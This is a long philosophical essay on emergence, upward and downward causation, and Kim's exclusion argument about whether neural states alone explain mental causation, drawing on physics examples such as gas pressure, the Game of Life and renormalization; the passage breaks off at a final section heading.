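# Upward and downward causation across scales, and whether neural states alone explain the mind

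## Levels, wholes and parts: the ideas the debate rests on

Upward causation occurs when the states of a system's parts affect the state of the whole. Downward causation occurs when a higher-level feature, such as a temperature, a voltage or an intention, affects something at a lower level. Philosophers, physicists, biologists and neuroscientists have long debated how descriptions of one system at different scales relate to each other. Almost all of them accept that parts affect wholes, but they disagree about whether facts about wholes ever make anything happen among the parts.

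The standard example is an everyday action, such as a student deciding to raise her arm and then raising it. We can say that she put up her hand because she intended to ask something. We can also describe only her cells, and say that neurons in the motor cortex fired, signals ran down the spinal cord, and muscle fibres in the shoulder contracted. Both descriptions seem true. Is the intention, then, a cause of what the neurons and muscles go on to do? And could someone who knew everything about the neurons explain all that happened without mentioning the intention? The answer to both questions could be yes, because the intention might be a real cause and also consist in neural activity, in which case a complete neural account would cover it under another name.

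These questions also arise for things other than minds. *Emergent Properties* (O'Connor, 2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a tornado. At any moment, a tornado depends on the dust, debris and smaller constituents in it. Yet it would be the same tornado with different dust, and a meteorologist can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. O'Connor calls this combination of dependence and autonomy "emergence", and most of the debate is about how much autonomy a whole can have while depending on its parts.

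### Three senses of "level"

The terms "higher level" and "lower level" misleadingly suggest floors in a building. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward doubts that any single account captures everything people have meant by "level", and he works with three senses of the word.

The most familiar way to define levels is by composition, where a thing is one level above its parts. Protons, neutrons and electrons make up atoms, atoms make up molecules, and molecules make up cells.

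Another sense of "level" concerns independence among variables, which are quantities that can take different values. Two sets lie at different levels when an investigator can explain how one behaves while ignoring most of the detail in the other. Chemists do this with the atomic nucleus. If the nuclear forces were different enough, there would be no stable atoms and no chemistry. But chemists need only a few numbers describing the nucleus, such as its mass and charge, and once those are known, further facts about its interior make no difference to how atoms combine.

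The remaining sense of "level" is based on tractability. Two descriptions lie at different levels when nobody can calculate or measure how to get from one to the other. For example, some models divide a single neuron into as many as 1,000 compartments and account well for its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive input. Modellers cannot combine those compartments into a workable model of the whole cell, so they use a different, much simpler model for the whole cell.

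The senses of "level" often agree, but not always. Electrons and nucleons are both parts of a molecule, yet chemistry depends closely on the electric forces of the electrons and hardly at all on the forces between nucleons. Viruses have helped to defeat armies despite being very small. So a thing's place in the order of parts and wholes does not determine whether its details matter to a given effect. Tractability also depends partly on human limits, whereas independence, as Woodward insists, is a fact about nature. An argument for higher-level causes is therefore weak if it appeals only to the difficulty of the lower-level calculation.

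### States and the relations between them

A container of gas is the usual place to learn the remaining vocabulary, because physicists understand both of its descriptions. Its micro-state is the position and momentum of every molecule, six numbers for each. Its macro-state consists of a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and volume. A rule that takes many micro-states to one macro-state is a coarse-graining. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes the rule for temperature as a map from all the molecular velocities to a single number:

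T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N)

Here m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ the average squared speed and N the number of molecules, in units that set Boltzmann's constant to one. The last bracket gives the size of the fluctuations, which is about a tenth of the temperature for a hundred molecules and one part in a hundred billion for 10²². A single molecule has a speed but no temperature. Averaging is one such rule, but there are others. In a magnet, for example, a physicist may replace each block of four atomic spins with one spin, set by majority vote. Every coarse-graining discards information, and experiments have to test whether the remaining information still predicts anything.

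Temperature supervenes on molecular motion, meaning that temperature cannot differ without some difference in how the molecules move. A lower-level state realizes a higher-level state when it makes that state present. When a gas is at 20 °C, for example, one exact arrangement of its molecules realizes that temperature. Multiple realization means that different lower-level states can realize the same higher-level state, as an enormous number of other arrangements would also have given 20 °C. Presumably the intention to raise an arm is also multiply realized, with somewhat different neurons active in two people, or in one person on two days.

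These relations are all determination rather than causation in the ordinary sense. The molecules' motion fixes the temperature at that same moment instead of producing it afterwards.

Causal closure, by contrast, is the thesis that every physical effect with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. If it is true, the contraction of the student's shoulder muscle has a sufficient physical cause, for instance in the nerve signals and the chemistry of the fibres. Many arguments against higher-level causes start from this thesis, including the best-known version of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument against mental causation. A stronger thesis, easily mistaken for closure, is that if anything is enough to bring about a micro-level event, then something else at the *micro-level* is enough to bring it about. Schmietendorf (2026) states it in *How causal is "circular causality"?*. Temperatures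 and voltages are physical quantities, so causal closure does not exclude them as causes. Only the micro-level thesis could rule them out, and it needs its own defence.

### Three readings of "downward causation"

When a stone breaks a window, it tears apart molecular bonds in the glass. A large object affects very small things, and nobody finds this puzzling. The bonds are parts of the window, not the stone, and Schmietendorf sets such cases aside as ordinary causation between large objects.

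Suppose someone stirs a large tank of water hard enough to make it turbulent. Eddies some metres across pass their motion to smaller eddies, and these to smaller ones still, until at about a millimetre the motion turns into heat. Woodward counts this as downward causation because the transfer takes time, so a variable describing the large-scale flow at one moment affects variables describing small regions of the same water later on. He thinks this is all most scientists have meant by the term. He adds that only variables can be causes or effects, and that because a tank of water and a molecule in it are things, the question of whether one causes the other is badly formed.

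The disputed reading is that a whole acts on the parts that make it up at that same instant. The motion of a body of water already includes the motion of each molecule in it, so calling the first a cause of the second comes close to saying that the molecule's motion causes itself. The philosopher John Heil objects to the claim on these grounds, William Bechtel and Carl Craver object to similar claims about mechanisms, and Woodward, who defends downward causation, agrees with all three about their examples. The claim still has defenders, including Robert Bishop, who holds that the rolling cells in a heated fluid influence their own fluid elements at the same instant. Schmietendorf points out that Bishop gives up the usual picture of a cause as something that comes before its effect and produces it, in favour of an older idea of form as a kind of cause.

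Influence over time could occur even if influence at the same instant were impossible, so examples of the first are not evidence for the second. The student's case involves both relations. Her intention comes before her shoulder muscle contracts, so it could cause the contraction in the ordinary way, over time. But the intention exists at the same time as the neural activity that realizes it, so the relation between those two is not ordinary causation over time.

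### Reduction and emergence

The question "Could the lower description explain everything?" also has several meanings, because reductionists have made different kinds of claims. Explanatory reduction is the claim that lower-level explanations can replace higher-level ones. Methodological reduction is advice to researchers to study higher-level phenomena with lower-level tools. Ontological reduction is the claim that a higher-level thing is nothing more than its constituents, with no laws or interactions beyond theirs.

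Someone can easily accept one of these and reject another. A psychologist may believe that the student's intention is nothing over and above activity in her brain, and still learn more by asking her why she raised her hand than by recording from her cortex. Likewise, meteorologists explain tornadoes without using particle physics. This is a fact about explanation and method, and it gives little reason to think that a tornado contains anything besides its constituents.

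There is a similar distinction between weak and strong emergence. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls higher-level behaviour weakly emergent when it follows from the parts and their interactions but can be derived only by working through those interactions step by step. A property is strongly emergent when it has causal powers that do not follow, even in principle, from the parts and their laws.

Supervenience does not decide between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, in the version that O'Connor's entry replaced, cites a definition by Brian McLaughlin on which strongly emergent properties supervene on the parts. They supervene by natural law rather than by logic, and some of the laws linking them to the parts are fundamental. Someone who believes in strong emergence can therefore accept that people with identical brains will always have identical minds,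 as long as they add that the link is a further basic law of nature that nobody could have derived from the physics of the brain.

### From Lewes to Campbell

The idea of emergence is older than the word. In 1843 John Stuart Mill distinguished causes whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, as when two forces push one body, from causes that combine as chemicals do, to give something unlike either. The English writer George Henry Lewes introduced the word in 1875. In *Resultants and Emergents*, he called an effect a resultant if we can trace each factor's contribution to it, as in the orbit of a planet, and an emergent if we cannot. His example of an emergent was water, which is unlike both oxygen and hydrogen. But he hoped that someone would one day "express the unseen process in a mathematical formula", and until then water would have to count as an emergent. On this view,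 emergence is a gap in knowledge that later work might close.

C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, was the most systematic of the British emergentists, who looked for a middle way between explaining life by physics alone and adding a special vital substance. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) looked for an explanatory gap between parts and whole that no later work could close. He considered a whole made of parts A, B and C in a relation R. Its properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in other kinds of whole. A clock's behaviour is not emergent, because a person who had never seen a clock could work it out from the springs, the wheels and the general laws of mechanics. Broad thought the properties of silver chloride were emergent, because chemists could learn them only by studying samples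 of it, and not by studying silver, chlorine or their other compounds. He still accepted that silver and chlorine completely determine those properties, in the sense that the same elements in the same arrangement always give the same compound. He therefore separated determination from deducibility. Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate the bond in a hydrogen molecule, which weakened Broad's chemical example but did not affect his definition.

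Samuel Alexander, another of the group, held a view closer to that of many philosophers today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that life and mind bring new qualities but no new forces. On his view, a being with unlimited powers of calculation who knew only physics could predict where all matter would go, but not the qualities of living and thinking things. He also thought that those qualities have effects. Kim revived more or less the question of whether they can have effects without adding new forces.

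The present debate about the brain began in the 1960s with Roger Sperry, a neurobiologist at the California Institute of Technology. In *Mind-Brain Interaction*, Sperry (1980) recalls that while preparing a lecture on brain evolution in the spring of 1964, he found himself committed to the view that mental powers, which emerge from brain activity, must exert control over the brain's electrical events. At a conference that year, he cautiously suggested that consciousness might have some causal use. The neurophysiologist John Eccles replied that circuits of neurons could in principle explain everything people do, so consciousness "seems to be absolutely unnecessary". Eccles added that he did not believe this but did not know the logical answer to it.

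Sperry's answer was that mental properties obey their own laws and govern the neural events from which they arise. He rejected dualism because he held that no mind exists apart from a working brain. He also claimed to differ from all earlier emergentists since Conwy Lloyd Morgan by giving mental qualities a direct influence on neurons, though this is a little unfair to Alexander. He conceded that the idea could not yet be tested directly by experiment, and relied on the fact that no critic had yet shown him a logical flaw in it.

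The phrase "downward causation" dates from a 1974 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell, who considered himself a reductionist and used the jaw of a termite as his example. His principle, as quoted in the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation*, is that the laws of the higher level restrain processes at the lower level, and those processes conform to them. The page illustrates this with a snow crystal. The physics of water molecules fixes every crystal's sixfold symmetry but not its shape, and once a shape has formed, molecules can occupy only the places it allows. This kind of restraint need not involve any force beyond those between molecules. Sperry makes the stronger claim that mental properties act by laws irreducible to those of neurophysiology.

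## How parts fix the behaviour of wholes

To derive the behaviour of a whole, a physicist first specifies its parts and the state of each one. She then writes down how the parts affect one another and adds the boundary conditions, which are the constraints the surroundings impose, such as the walls of a container. Next she calculates how the parts evolve under these conditions. Finally, she coarse-grains, replacing the final micro-state with a few quantities that describe the whole.

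### Pressure from molecules

Put N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L, far enough apart that they hardly affect one another. A molecule moving towards one wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ. It crosses the box and returns after a time 2L/vₓ, so its average force on the wall is mvₓ²/L. Now add up the forces from all N molecules and divide by the wall's area, L². No direction is special, so each of the three directions accounts for a third of the average squared speed, and the pressure in a volume V = L³ is

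P = N m⟨v²⟩ / 3V

In air at 20 °C, molecules have a typical speed of about 500 metres per second, and a cubic metre of air has a mass of about 1.2 kilograms. The formula gives a pressure of ⅓ × 1.2 × 500², or 100,000 pascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure. Since ⅓m⟨v²⟩ is also the temperature in the units used earlier, the formula becomes the ideal gas law, PV = NT.

The averaging discards the position and direction of every molecule and keeps one fact about their speeds. For most purposes this loses nothing useful, because the gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without the missing information. But some predictions need it. For example, a smoke particle is so small that uneven collisions push it about, so nobody can work out its path from the pressure and temperature.

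Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a general test of whether a coarse-graining has kept the right things. Let a be a micro-state and Φ the coarse-graining rule. One route to a prediction runs the micro-level law first and then applies Φ. The other applies Φ first and then runs a law stated only in macro-level terms. The macro-level theory emerges from the micro-level one if both routes arrive at the same place:

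Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a))

Here E stands for the law that determines how a state changes over time. The Earth's orbit passes the test. An astronomer could in principle follow every particle in the Earth for a year and then calculate their centre of mass, or she could calculate the centre of mass today and apply Newton's laws to that single point, and the two results would approximately agree. Most ways of discarding information would fail the test, and Carroll and Parola think it remarkable that any succeed. They require only approximate agreement, within a limited range of conditions.

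The two operations in the test correspond to two relations between parts and wholes. Applying Φ corresponds to determination, since the particles fix the centre of mass at that same moment. Applying E corresponds to causation, because the particles' motions now affect where the centre of mass will be later.

The gas law also contains V, the volume of the box, which is not a property of the molecules. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, describes an insulated gas behind a piston. Molecular collisions determine the force on the piston, but slowly pushing the piston in raises the average energy of the molecules. The upward derivation can explain this only if it includes the wall, because the molecules gain energy by rebounding faster from the wall as it approaches.

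### A pattern that follows from the rules, but only by running them

For a gas, we can use a short formula instead of tracking how the parts evolve. No such formula is available for the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every tick, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. The pattern below, with # for a living cell, is a glider.

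```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row have one living neighbour each, so both die. The other three living cells have two or three and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours and come alive. Each later step also removes two cells, adds two and keeps three. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right.

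Nothing has moved, because cells stay in place, and the rule contains no reference to gliders. Yet anyone who has worked through the four steps can predict, without using the rule again, that a glider in empty space will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal after 4,000 ticks.

Such shortcuts are uncommon. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers another pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, which grows irregularly and produces gliders. The only known way to tell whether it will grow for ever is to run the rule, and the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps. Running the rule is also generally the only way to tell whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider. Bedau counts both outcomes as weakly emergent, because only a simulation can derive them from the cell rule. Laws about such outcomes can still exist. By running many random grids, an observer can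 measure how often gliders appear and state the result as a probability, which she could not have calculated beforehand.

Bedau says the need for simulation is a fact about the system rather than about us, and that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate, only faster. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, also bases emergence on this need, called computational irreducibility, to define it without mentioning an observer. Bedau points out that patterns in the Game of Life can act as a universal computer. A theorem about computers then implies that no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But the theorem is about all patterns taken together, and does not show that the R pentomino in particular has no shortcut. Bedau calls that pattern underivable, but his reason is that, as far as anyone knows, running the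 rule is the only way to find out what it does. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), whether even an ideal calculator would have to simulate depends on which formal theories she may use. So weak emergence seems to be objective only once someone has fixed the permitted methods of derivation.

Behaviour that a shortcut fails to predict is also easily mistaken for strong emergence. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, tried to predict the density of living cells that the Game of Life approaches in the long run. A model built up from the cell rule gave the wrong answer, while simple models of the population worked once he had fitted them to simulations. He suggests that the density is strongly emergent. But the simulations that gave the right density used only the cell rule, so the density follows from that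 rule and is at most weakly emergent on Bedau's definition.

### Why most details make no difference

Higher-level theories would be of little use if every change among the parts altered the whole. Often the whole is unaffected because its parts are much smaller and change much faster than it does. A cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, so an engineer can treat it as a single point in a wind tunnel and still average over millions of molecules. Each molecule collides billions of times a second, while the wind changes over seconds, so collisions even out local differences well before the flow changes noticeably.

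Near some phase transitions the gap disappears, and yet the details still do not matter. When someone heats a magnet, its magnetization falls smoothly to zero at a critical temperature T_c. Just below it, patches of aligned atoms exist at every size from a few atoms upwards, so there is no intermediate scale at which to average. The magnetization m follows

m ∝ (T_c − T)^β

A fluid also has a critical point, where the difference in density between liquid and vapour vanishes. That difference follows the same formula, and *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) gives the exponent β as about 0.33 both for fluids and for uniaxial magnets, whose atoms can align only along one axis. Chemistry hardly affects β, a pattern physicists call universality. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists measured values of 0.326 for hydrogen and 0.333 for germane (a germanium compound), which agree within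 their margins of error. It reports good agreement overall, with several remarkable discrepancies.

The explanation comes from renormalization, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson, among others, developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It applies coarse-graining repeatedly, to the laws as well as the states. For example, physicists can start with a grid of atomic spins, each pointing up or down, and a list of the strengths of their interactions. They replace each small block of spins with a single spin, then work out a new list of strengths for the interactions between block spins that would reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the original grid. They then shrink the picture so that the blocks are as far apart as the old spins were, and repeat the process.

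For a magnet exactly at its critical temperature, the list of strengths approaches a fixed point, a set of values that a further round leaves unchanged. Near the fixed point, suitable combinations of the strengths change in a simple way. If u measures how far one such combination is from its fixed value, and each block is b spins wide, then a single round gives

u′ = b^y u

The difference shrinks with each round if y is negative and grows if y is positive. If y is −1 and b is 2, for example, it halves each time, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of it remains. Physicists call differences that shrink irrelevant. The distance from the critical temperature grows, so an experimenter has to set the temperature very carefully. Two magnets, or a magnet and a fluid, have the same exponents when all the differences between them are irrelevant.

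The method also shows that the exponent β depends on the number of dimensions but not on the arrangement of neighbours. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) compares two-dimensional models with different lattices and different numbers of neighbours for each spin, and β is exactly 1/8 in all of them.

Philosophers disagree about whether universality counts against reduction. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) reports Robert Batterman's view that explaining universality requires mathematical operations that nobody can recover from a finite lower-level description. Batterman has a point, since a perfectly sharp transition exists only in the mathematics of infinitely many particles, and real magnets are finite. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, reply that universality is the familiar idea of multiple realizability and does not prevent us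 from deducing the higher-level theory from the lower-level one. Batterman's point seems to show only that the explanation uses an idealization. The calculation still starts from interactions between spins and derives the result that most differences among those interactions fade. It therefore explains upward, but it explains what many systems have in common rather than the behaviour of one magnet.

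Because of universality, the success of a macro-level theory is poor evidence for any particular account of the parts. McKenzie notes, for example, that a gas of weakly interacting particles obeys the same gas law whether its particles follow classical or quantum mechanics.

### What "more is different" claims

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepts that the same fundamental laws control all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, though he is often cited as an opponent of reduction. He rejects what he calls the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe. He writes that "psychology is not applied biology," since each science needs its own concepts and generalizations. Finding them, he argues, is as fundamental as finding the laws of particles.

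His main evidence concerns symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics do not favour either orientation of the pyramid, and the nitrogen tunnels through the base and back about 30 billion times a second. Phosphine, a heavier molecule of the same shape, inverts a tenth as often. Nobody had observed inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier again. Some crystals could reverse their electrical polarity without a change in energy, but they are so large that no reversal would occur within the age of the universe. The laws are equally symmetrical in all these cases, but as the objects get larger, their actual states stop displaying the symmetry. Physicists call this symmetry breaking.

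Anderson's claim is about what scientists can work out. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, 30 years before they explained it. This is good evidence that knowing the laws is not enough to work out how large systems behave. But the eventual explanation used those same laws, so the case doesn't support strong emergence, the view that large systems have powers that their parts and the laws don't account for.

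### Parts that behave differently in company

In the Game of Life and in Anderson's examples, the rules for the parts are known, and the difficulty lies in working out their consequences. Biologists often have an earlier problem, which is finding out what the rules are. Wedgwood, McGivern and Harris (2026), in *Identifying and investigating emergent behaviour in neural systems*, divide reductionism about the brain into three principles to make room for this problem. Derivability is the principle that every function of the brain follows from the features of its components. Separability adds that researchers can learn those features by studying the components in relative isolation, as if they fitted together like Lego bricks. Practical optimism is the expectation that better computers and measurements will overcome the remaining difficulties. Accepting or rejecting these principles gives five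 strategies:

| Strategy | Derivability | Separability | Practical optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Old-Fashioned Reductionism (GOFR) | yes | yes | yes |
| Practical pessimism | yes | yes | no |
| Optimistic non-separability | yes | no | yes |
| Pessimistic non-separability | yes | no | no |
| NO-GOFR | no | no | no |

Wedgwood and colleagues link practical pessimism with weak emergence and the last strategy with strong emergence. They think optimistic non-separability, which has received much less attention, is the most promising strategy for understanding much of the brain's behaviour. Their main evidence comes from tissue cultures. Researchers grew neurons from the rat hippocampus together with astrocytes, a kind of supporting cell. In three-dimensional cultures, the nerve fibres formed bundles and the astrocytes divided the space into separate territories. Neither happened in flat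 cultures of the same cells. This is mostly because cells in a flat culture interact with the plate and the fluid around them, whereas in three dimensions they interact mainly with each other. Similarly, amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease, develop in three-dimensional tissue models of the disease but not in two-dimensional ones.

A new behaviour in a group of cells does not by itself refute separability. Two neurons that cannot sustain a rhythm alone may fire in alternation once synapses connect them, and a modeller who has measured the cells and the synapses can compute that rhythm. The cultures are a harder case because measurements in a flat dish misrepresent how the cells affect one another, so a model built from them would be wrong about the tissue however powerful the computer.

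Even Wedgwood and colleagues' example of successful old-fashioned reductionism is doubtful. They say that synapse density rose linearly as experimenters seeded more neurons in a dish, so we can work out the number of synapses from the number of neurons. But the title of the paper they cite says that the ratio of synapses to neurons is inversely related to neuronal density. If so, doubling the neurons does not double the synapses, because each neuron has fewer synapses when neurons are more crowded.

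This does not make the tissue strongly emergent. The bundles still form because of what each cell does, and a full enough description of a cell would include how it behaves among others. Broad's stricter definition of emergence allowed for this by counting knowledge of the parts "in other kinds of whole" as well as in isolation. A biologist who learns the rules from a small three-dimensional culture and uses them to predict larger tissue is deriving the whole from its parts, but she has to study how the cells behave together in a suitable culture.

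### What upward dependence allows

Carroll and Parola classify the possibilities from a physics perspective. They ask how the map Φ relates the parts at one level to those at the other, and try to avoid words that depend on the observer, such as "surprising".

Carroll and Parola's type 0 requires only that Φ pass the test described earlier, whether or not the lower level divides into parts. Classical mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics in this way, since an entangled quantum state does not split into separate states for each particle. In type 1, each higher-level object consists of particular lower-level objects nearby. If a short formula gives the map, as with the density of a fluid, the emergence is "direct" (1a). If the map needs something close to a list of cases, as with their example of gliders, it is "incompressible" (1b). Bedau's measure is different, because it concerns the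 work of deriving what happens next. A lone glider is easy to predict, and a list of its phases is quite short, so it is a rather weak example of incompressibility. Carroll and Parola do say the distinction is one of degree.

In Type 2, no local group of parts makes up the higher-level state. The paper suggests that mental states may be like this. The student's intention to raise her arm might correspond to a state of all her neurons together, but not to any one cluster of them. It would still supervene on her neurons.

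The lower level fails to fix the higher only in type 3. The larger system has extra variables, independent of the micro-state, which affect the parts in certain large arrangements but have no effect in experiments on a few particles. An electron in a brain might then move differently than particle physics predicts. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to believe this and many reasons to doubt it, but they show that it can be stated without contradiction. They equate type 3 with strong emergence, which makes their definition of strong emergence too narrow. If the extra variables are independent of the micro-state, two people with identical brains could have different minds, but on McLaughlin's definition strongly emergent properties do supervene on the parts.

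Carroll and Parola hold that downward causation is strictly impossible in types 1 and 2, because the dynamics of the parts are complete on their own. An observer who sees only the large scale might think that a higher-level feature was pushing the parts around, which Carroll and Parola call "counterfeit" downward causation. Yet turbulent water is a clear case of type 1, and Woodward counts the effect of its large eddies on smaller regions as ordinary downward causation. Woodward can agree with Carroll and Parola on how every molecule moves, but they disagree about whether a complete account of the molecules leaves the eddies with nothing to cause.

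## The argument that lower-level causes leave no work for higher-level ones

The best-known argument that a complete account of the parts leaves the whole with nothing to cause is Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. Its main target is non-reductive physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all mental facts even though mental properties are not physical properties. Let M be a mental property, such as the student's intention to raise her arm, and let P be the neural activity that realizes it. The argument runs as follows.

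1. **Distinctness:** M is not identical with P or with any other physical property.
2. **Supervenience:** M is present only when some physical property such as P is present, and P guarantees M.
3. **Causal closure:** If a physical event has a sufficient cause at some time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
4. **No systematic double causation:** Physical events do not regularly have two distinct sufficient causes at once.
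5. **Conclusion:** M causes no physical event. It could cause a mental event only by causing a physical one, so it causes nothing.

Suppose the intention causes the student's shoulder muscle to contract. By closure, the contraction also has a sufficient physical cause at that time, and P is the obvious candidate. By distinctness, M and P are two separate causes. Unless every deliberate action has two sufficient causes, we must reject either M or P as a cause, and closure requires us to keep the physical one, P.

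The conclusion is a form of epiphenomenalism, the view that mental properties have no effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out that bodies without minds would then behave exactly as ours do. Few philosophers can believe this, so most treat the argument as proof that at least one premise is false. Kim did too, and he wanted to give up the distinctness premise.

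### From one thought to another by way of the brain

Kim (2006), in *Emergence: Core ideas and issues*, argues that a thought can cause another thought only by causing neural activity. Suppose the student's intention M makes her worry that her question is silly, and call the worry M\*. The worry supervenes on some neural activity P\*, so whenever P\* is present, M\* is present at the same moment, no matter what came before. M can therefore bring about M\* only by bringing about P\*. People reason this way about painkillers, which can remove a pain only by removing the neural state it depends on.

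P is now an alternative to M as the cause of P\*. P guarantees M, so if M is sufficient for P\*, so is P. M cannot be an intermediate step in a causal chain from P to P\*, because P determines M but does not cause it.

The argument is weak where it moves from "P is sufficient for P\*" to "P is the cause of P\*", because a sufficient condition can include a lot that is irrelevant. A red stone thrown hard at a window is sufficient to break it, but the stone's colour makes no difference. Some philosophers therefore look for the cause that does make the difference to the effect, which may be M rather than P.

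### Sperry's vortex

Kim had a separate objection to Roger Sperry's claim that mental properties govern neurons. Sperry compared nerve impulses in a conscious brain to drops of water that an eddy carries along, and added that the conscious properties depend in turn on the neurons. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim (1999) asks whether conscious properties can govern neurons at the same instant that they depend on them.

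An eddy is nothing but water molecules moving in a certain pattern, so it exists at noon only if each of its molecules has the right motion at noon. Suppose that the eddy, at noon, causes one of these molecules to acquire that motion. Then the molecule does not already have it, so the pattern is incomplete and there is no eddy to cause anything.

The argument assumes that a thing can use a power at a given moment only if it already has the property that gives it the power. Kim finds this assumption plausible, but he admits that someone could reject it and accept causal circles. Anyone who holds, as Robert Bishop does, that a whole can act on its parts at the same instant must either reject the assumption or explain how a whole can influence its parts without bringing about their states.

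A time delay removes the circularity. The eddy at noon can affect how a molecule moves one second later, because that later motion is not part of what made up the eddy at noon. Kim thinks such cases are very common. In his example, he walks to the kitchen for water, and ten seconds later his organs are in the kitchen too. He sees nothing mysterious in this, and he doubts that Sperry needed a stronger kind of downward causation.

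The exclusion argument still applies when the effect comes after its cause, because it never relied on circularity. The student's intention comes before her muscle contracts, but so does P, the neural activity that realizes the intention. Both remain candidate causes, and P still seems sufficient on its own to cause the contraction.

### Making the two causes one

If M is identical to P, there is only one cause and nothing to exclude. Kim describes how this could work for pain. Philosophers first define pain by what it does, for example as a state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically makes an animal avoid the source. Neuroscientists then look for the state that plays this role. If they find that in humans it is a certain pattern of activity, each human pain is an occurrence of that pattern, with all its causal powers.

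Multiple realization creates a difficulty, because a very different state may play the causal role of pain in an octopus. "Pain" would then name different properties in humans and octopuses, with no single property of pain common to both. Kim accepts this consequence. The method also works only for properties that can be defined by a causal role, and he doubts that the felt quality of pain is one of them. This makes consciousness the most likely candidate for strong emergence.

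Some philosophers try to avoid this problem by identifying only instances. On their view, the student's intention on this occasion is a particular piece of neural activity, while the type "intention" covers many different pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reports the worry that we can still ask whether this instance raises her arm because it is an intention or because it is neural activity. According to Glennan's review of *Philosophical and Scientific Perspectives on Downward Causation*, Sophie Gibb replies in an essay that the question doesn't arise for anyone who truly accepts the identity. Her reply is convincing if the mental property and the neural property are identical. But if only the instances are identical, there are still two types, and it is fair to ask which of them matters to the effect.

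### Two causes that do not compete

Other philosophers accept that mental and physical events are distinct but question the ban on double causation. Kroedel (2019), in *The Exclusion Problem*, separates the ban into two claims. The first is that an effect with two simultaneous causes is overdetermined, as when two members of a firing squad hit the victim at once. The second is that the effects of mental events are not regularly overdetermined.

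The claim about two causes is false as it stands. Kroedel imagines a jury of two that can convict only if both jurors agree. Both vote to convict, and the defendant goes to jail. Each vote is a cause, since the defendant would have gone free without it, but neither was enough on its own. Morris (2022), in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?*, gives an example from Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane in which each cause does seem to be enough. A hammer rests on soft clay and leaves a dent. The hammer caused the dent and so did its head, but not in the way that two people who shoot the same victim both cause the death.

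Karen Bennett proposed a test for real overdetermination. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if both of these statements are true, and not merely true because they describe something impossible:

- If the first cause had occurred without the second, the effect would still have occurred.
- If the second cause had occurred without the first, the effect would still have occurred.

A firing squad passes this test. If P guarantees M, however, the student could not have had the neural activity without the intention. The statement "if P had occurred without M, her arm would still have gone up" is then true only in the trivial sense in which logicians count any conditional with an impossible first part as true, so M and P do not overdetermine the movement. A dualist who thinks that P could have occurred without M if the laws linking brain and mind had failed cannot give this reply. In that case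 the student's arm would presumably have gone up anyway, so the statement is true in the ordinary way.

Kroedel thinks that dualists can attack the other statement instead. His example is a person whose headache makes her reach for an aspirin, and he supposes, as philosophers customarily do, that "c-fibres" realize headaches. If she had had the headache without any c-fibre activity, something else would have had to realize it, perhaps implanted "x-fibres". The easiest implant might have left some outgoing connections broken, so her hand might not have moved.

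This seems to depend too much on how P is described. If P is c-fibre activity in general, replacing it requires surgery, but if P is the exact state of every cell, the nearest alternative is a slightly different pattern in the same fibres, and her hand would almost certainly still have moved. *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003) makes a similar point about Cain and Abel. If they had eaten the same kinds of food for ten years, but made of different individual molecules, the strangling would have involved different molecules and Abel would still have died.

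Morris accepts that an effect can coherently have both a mental and a physical cause, but he objects on grounds of simplicity. In a firing squad, each shot has some effects of its own, such as its noise, whereas non-reductive physicalists hold that every physical effect of a mental cause also has a sufficient physical cause. He asks why anyone should believe in a whole class of causes that are always redundant, though he grants that the force of this appeal is controversial. Its force seems limited here. Simplicity is a good reason not to add a soul to the brain, but someone who already accepts the physical cause P, and accepts that P guarantees the mental cause M, adds no independent ingredient to the world by mentioning M.

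### Higher-level powers as some of the lower-level powers

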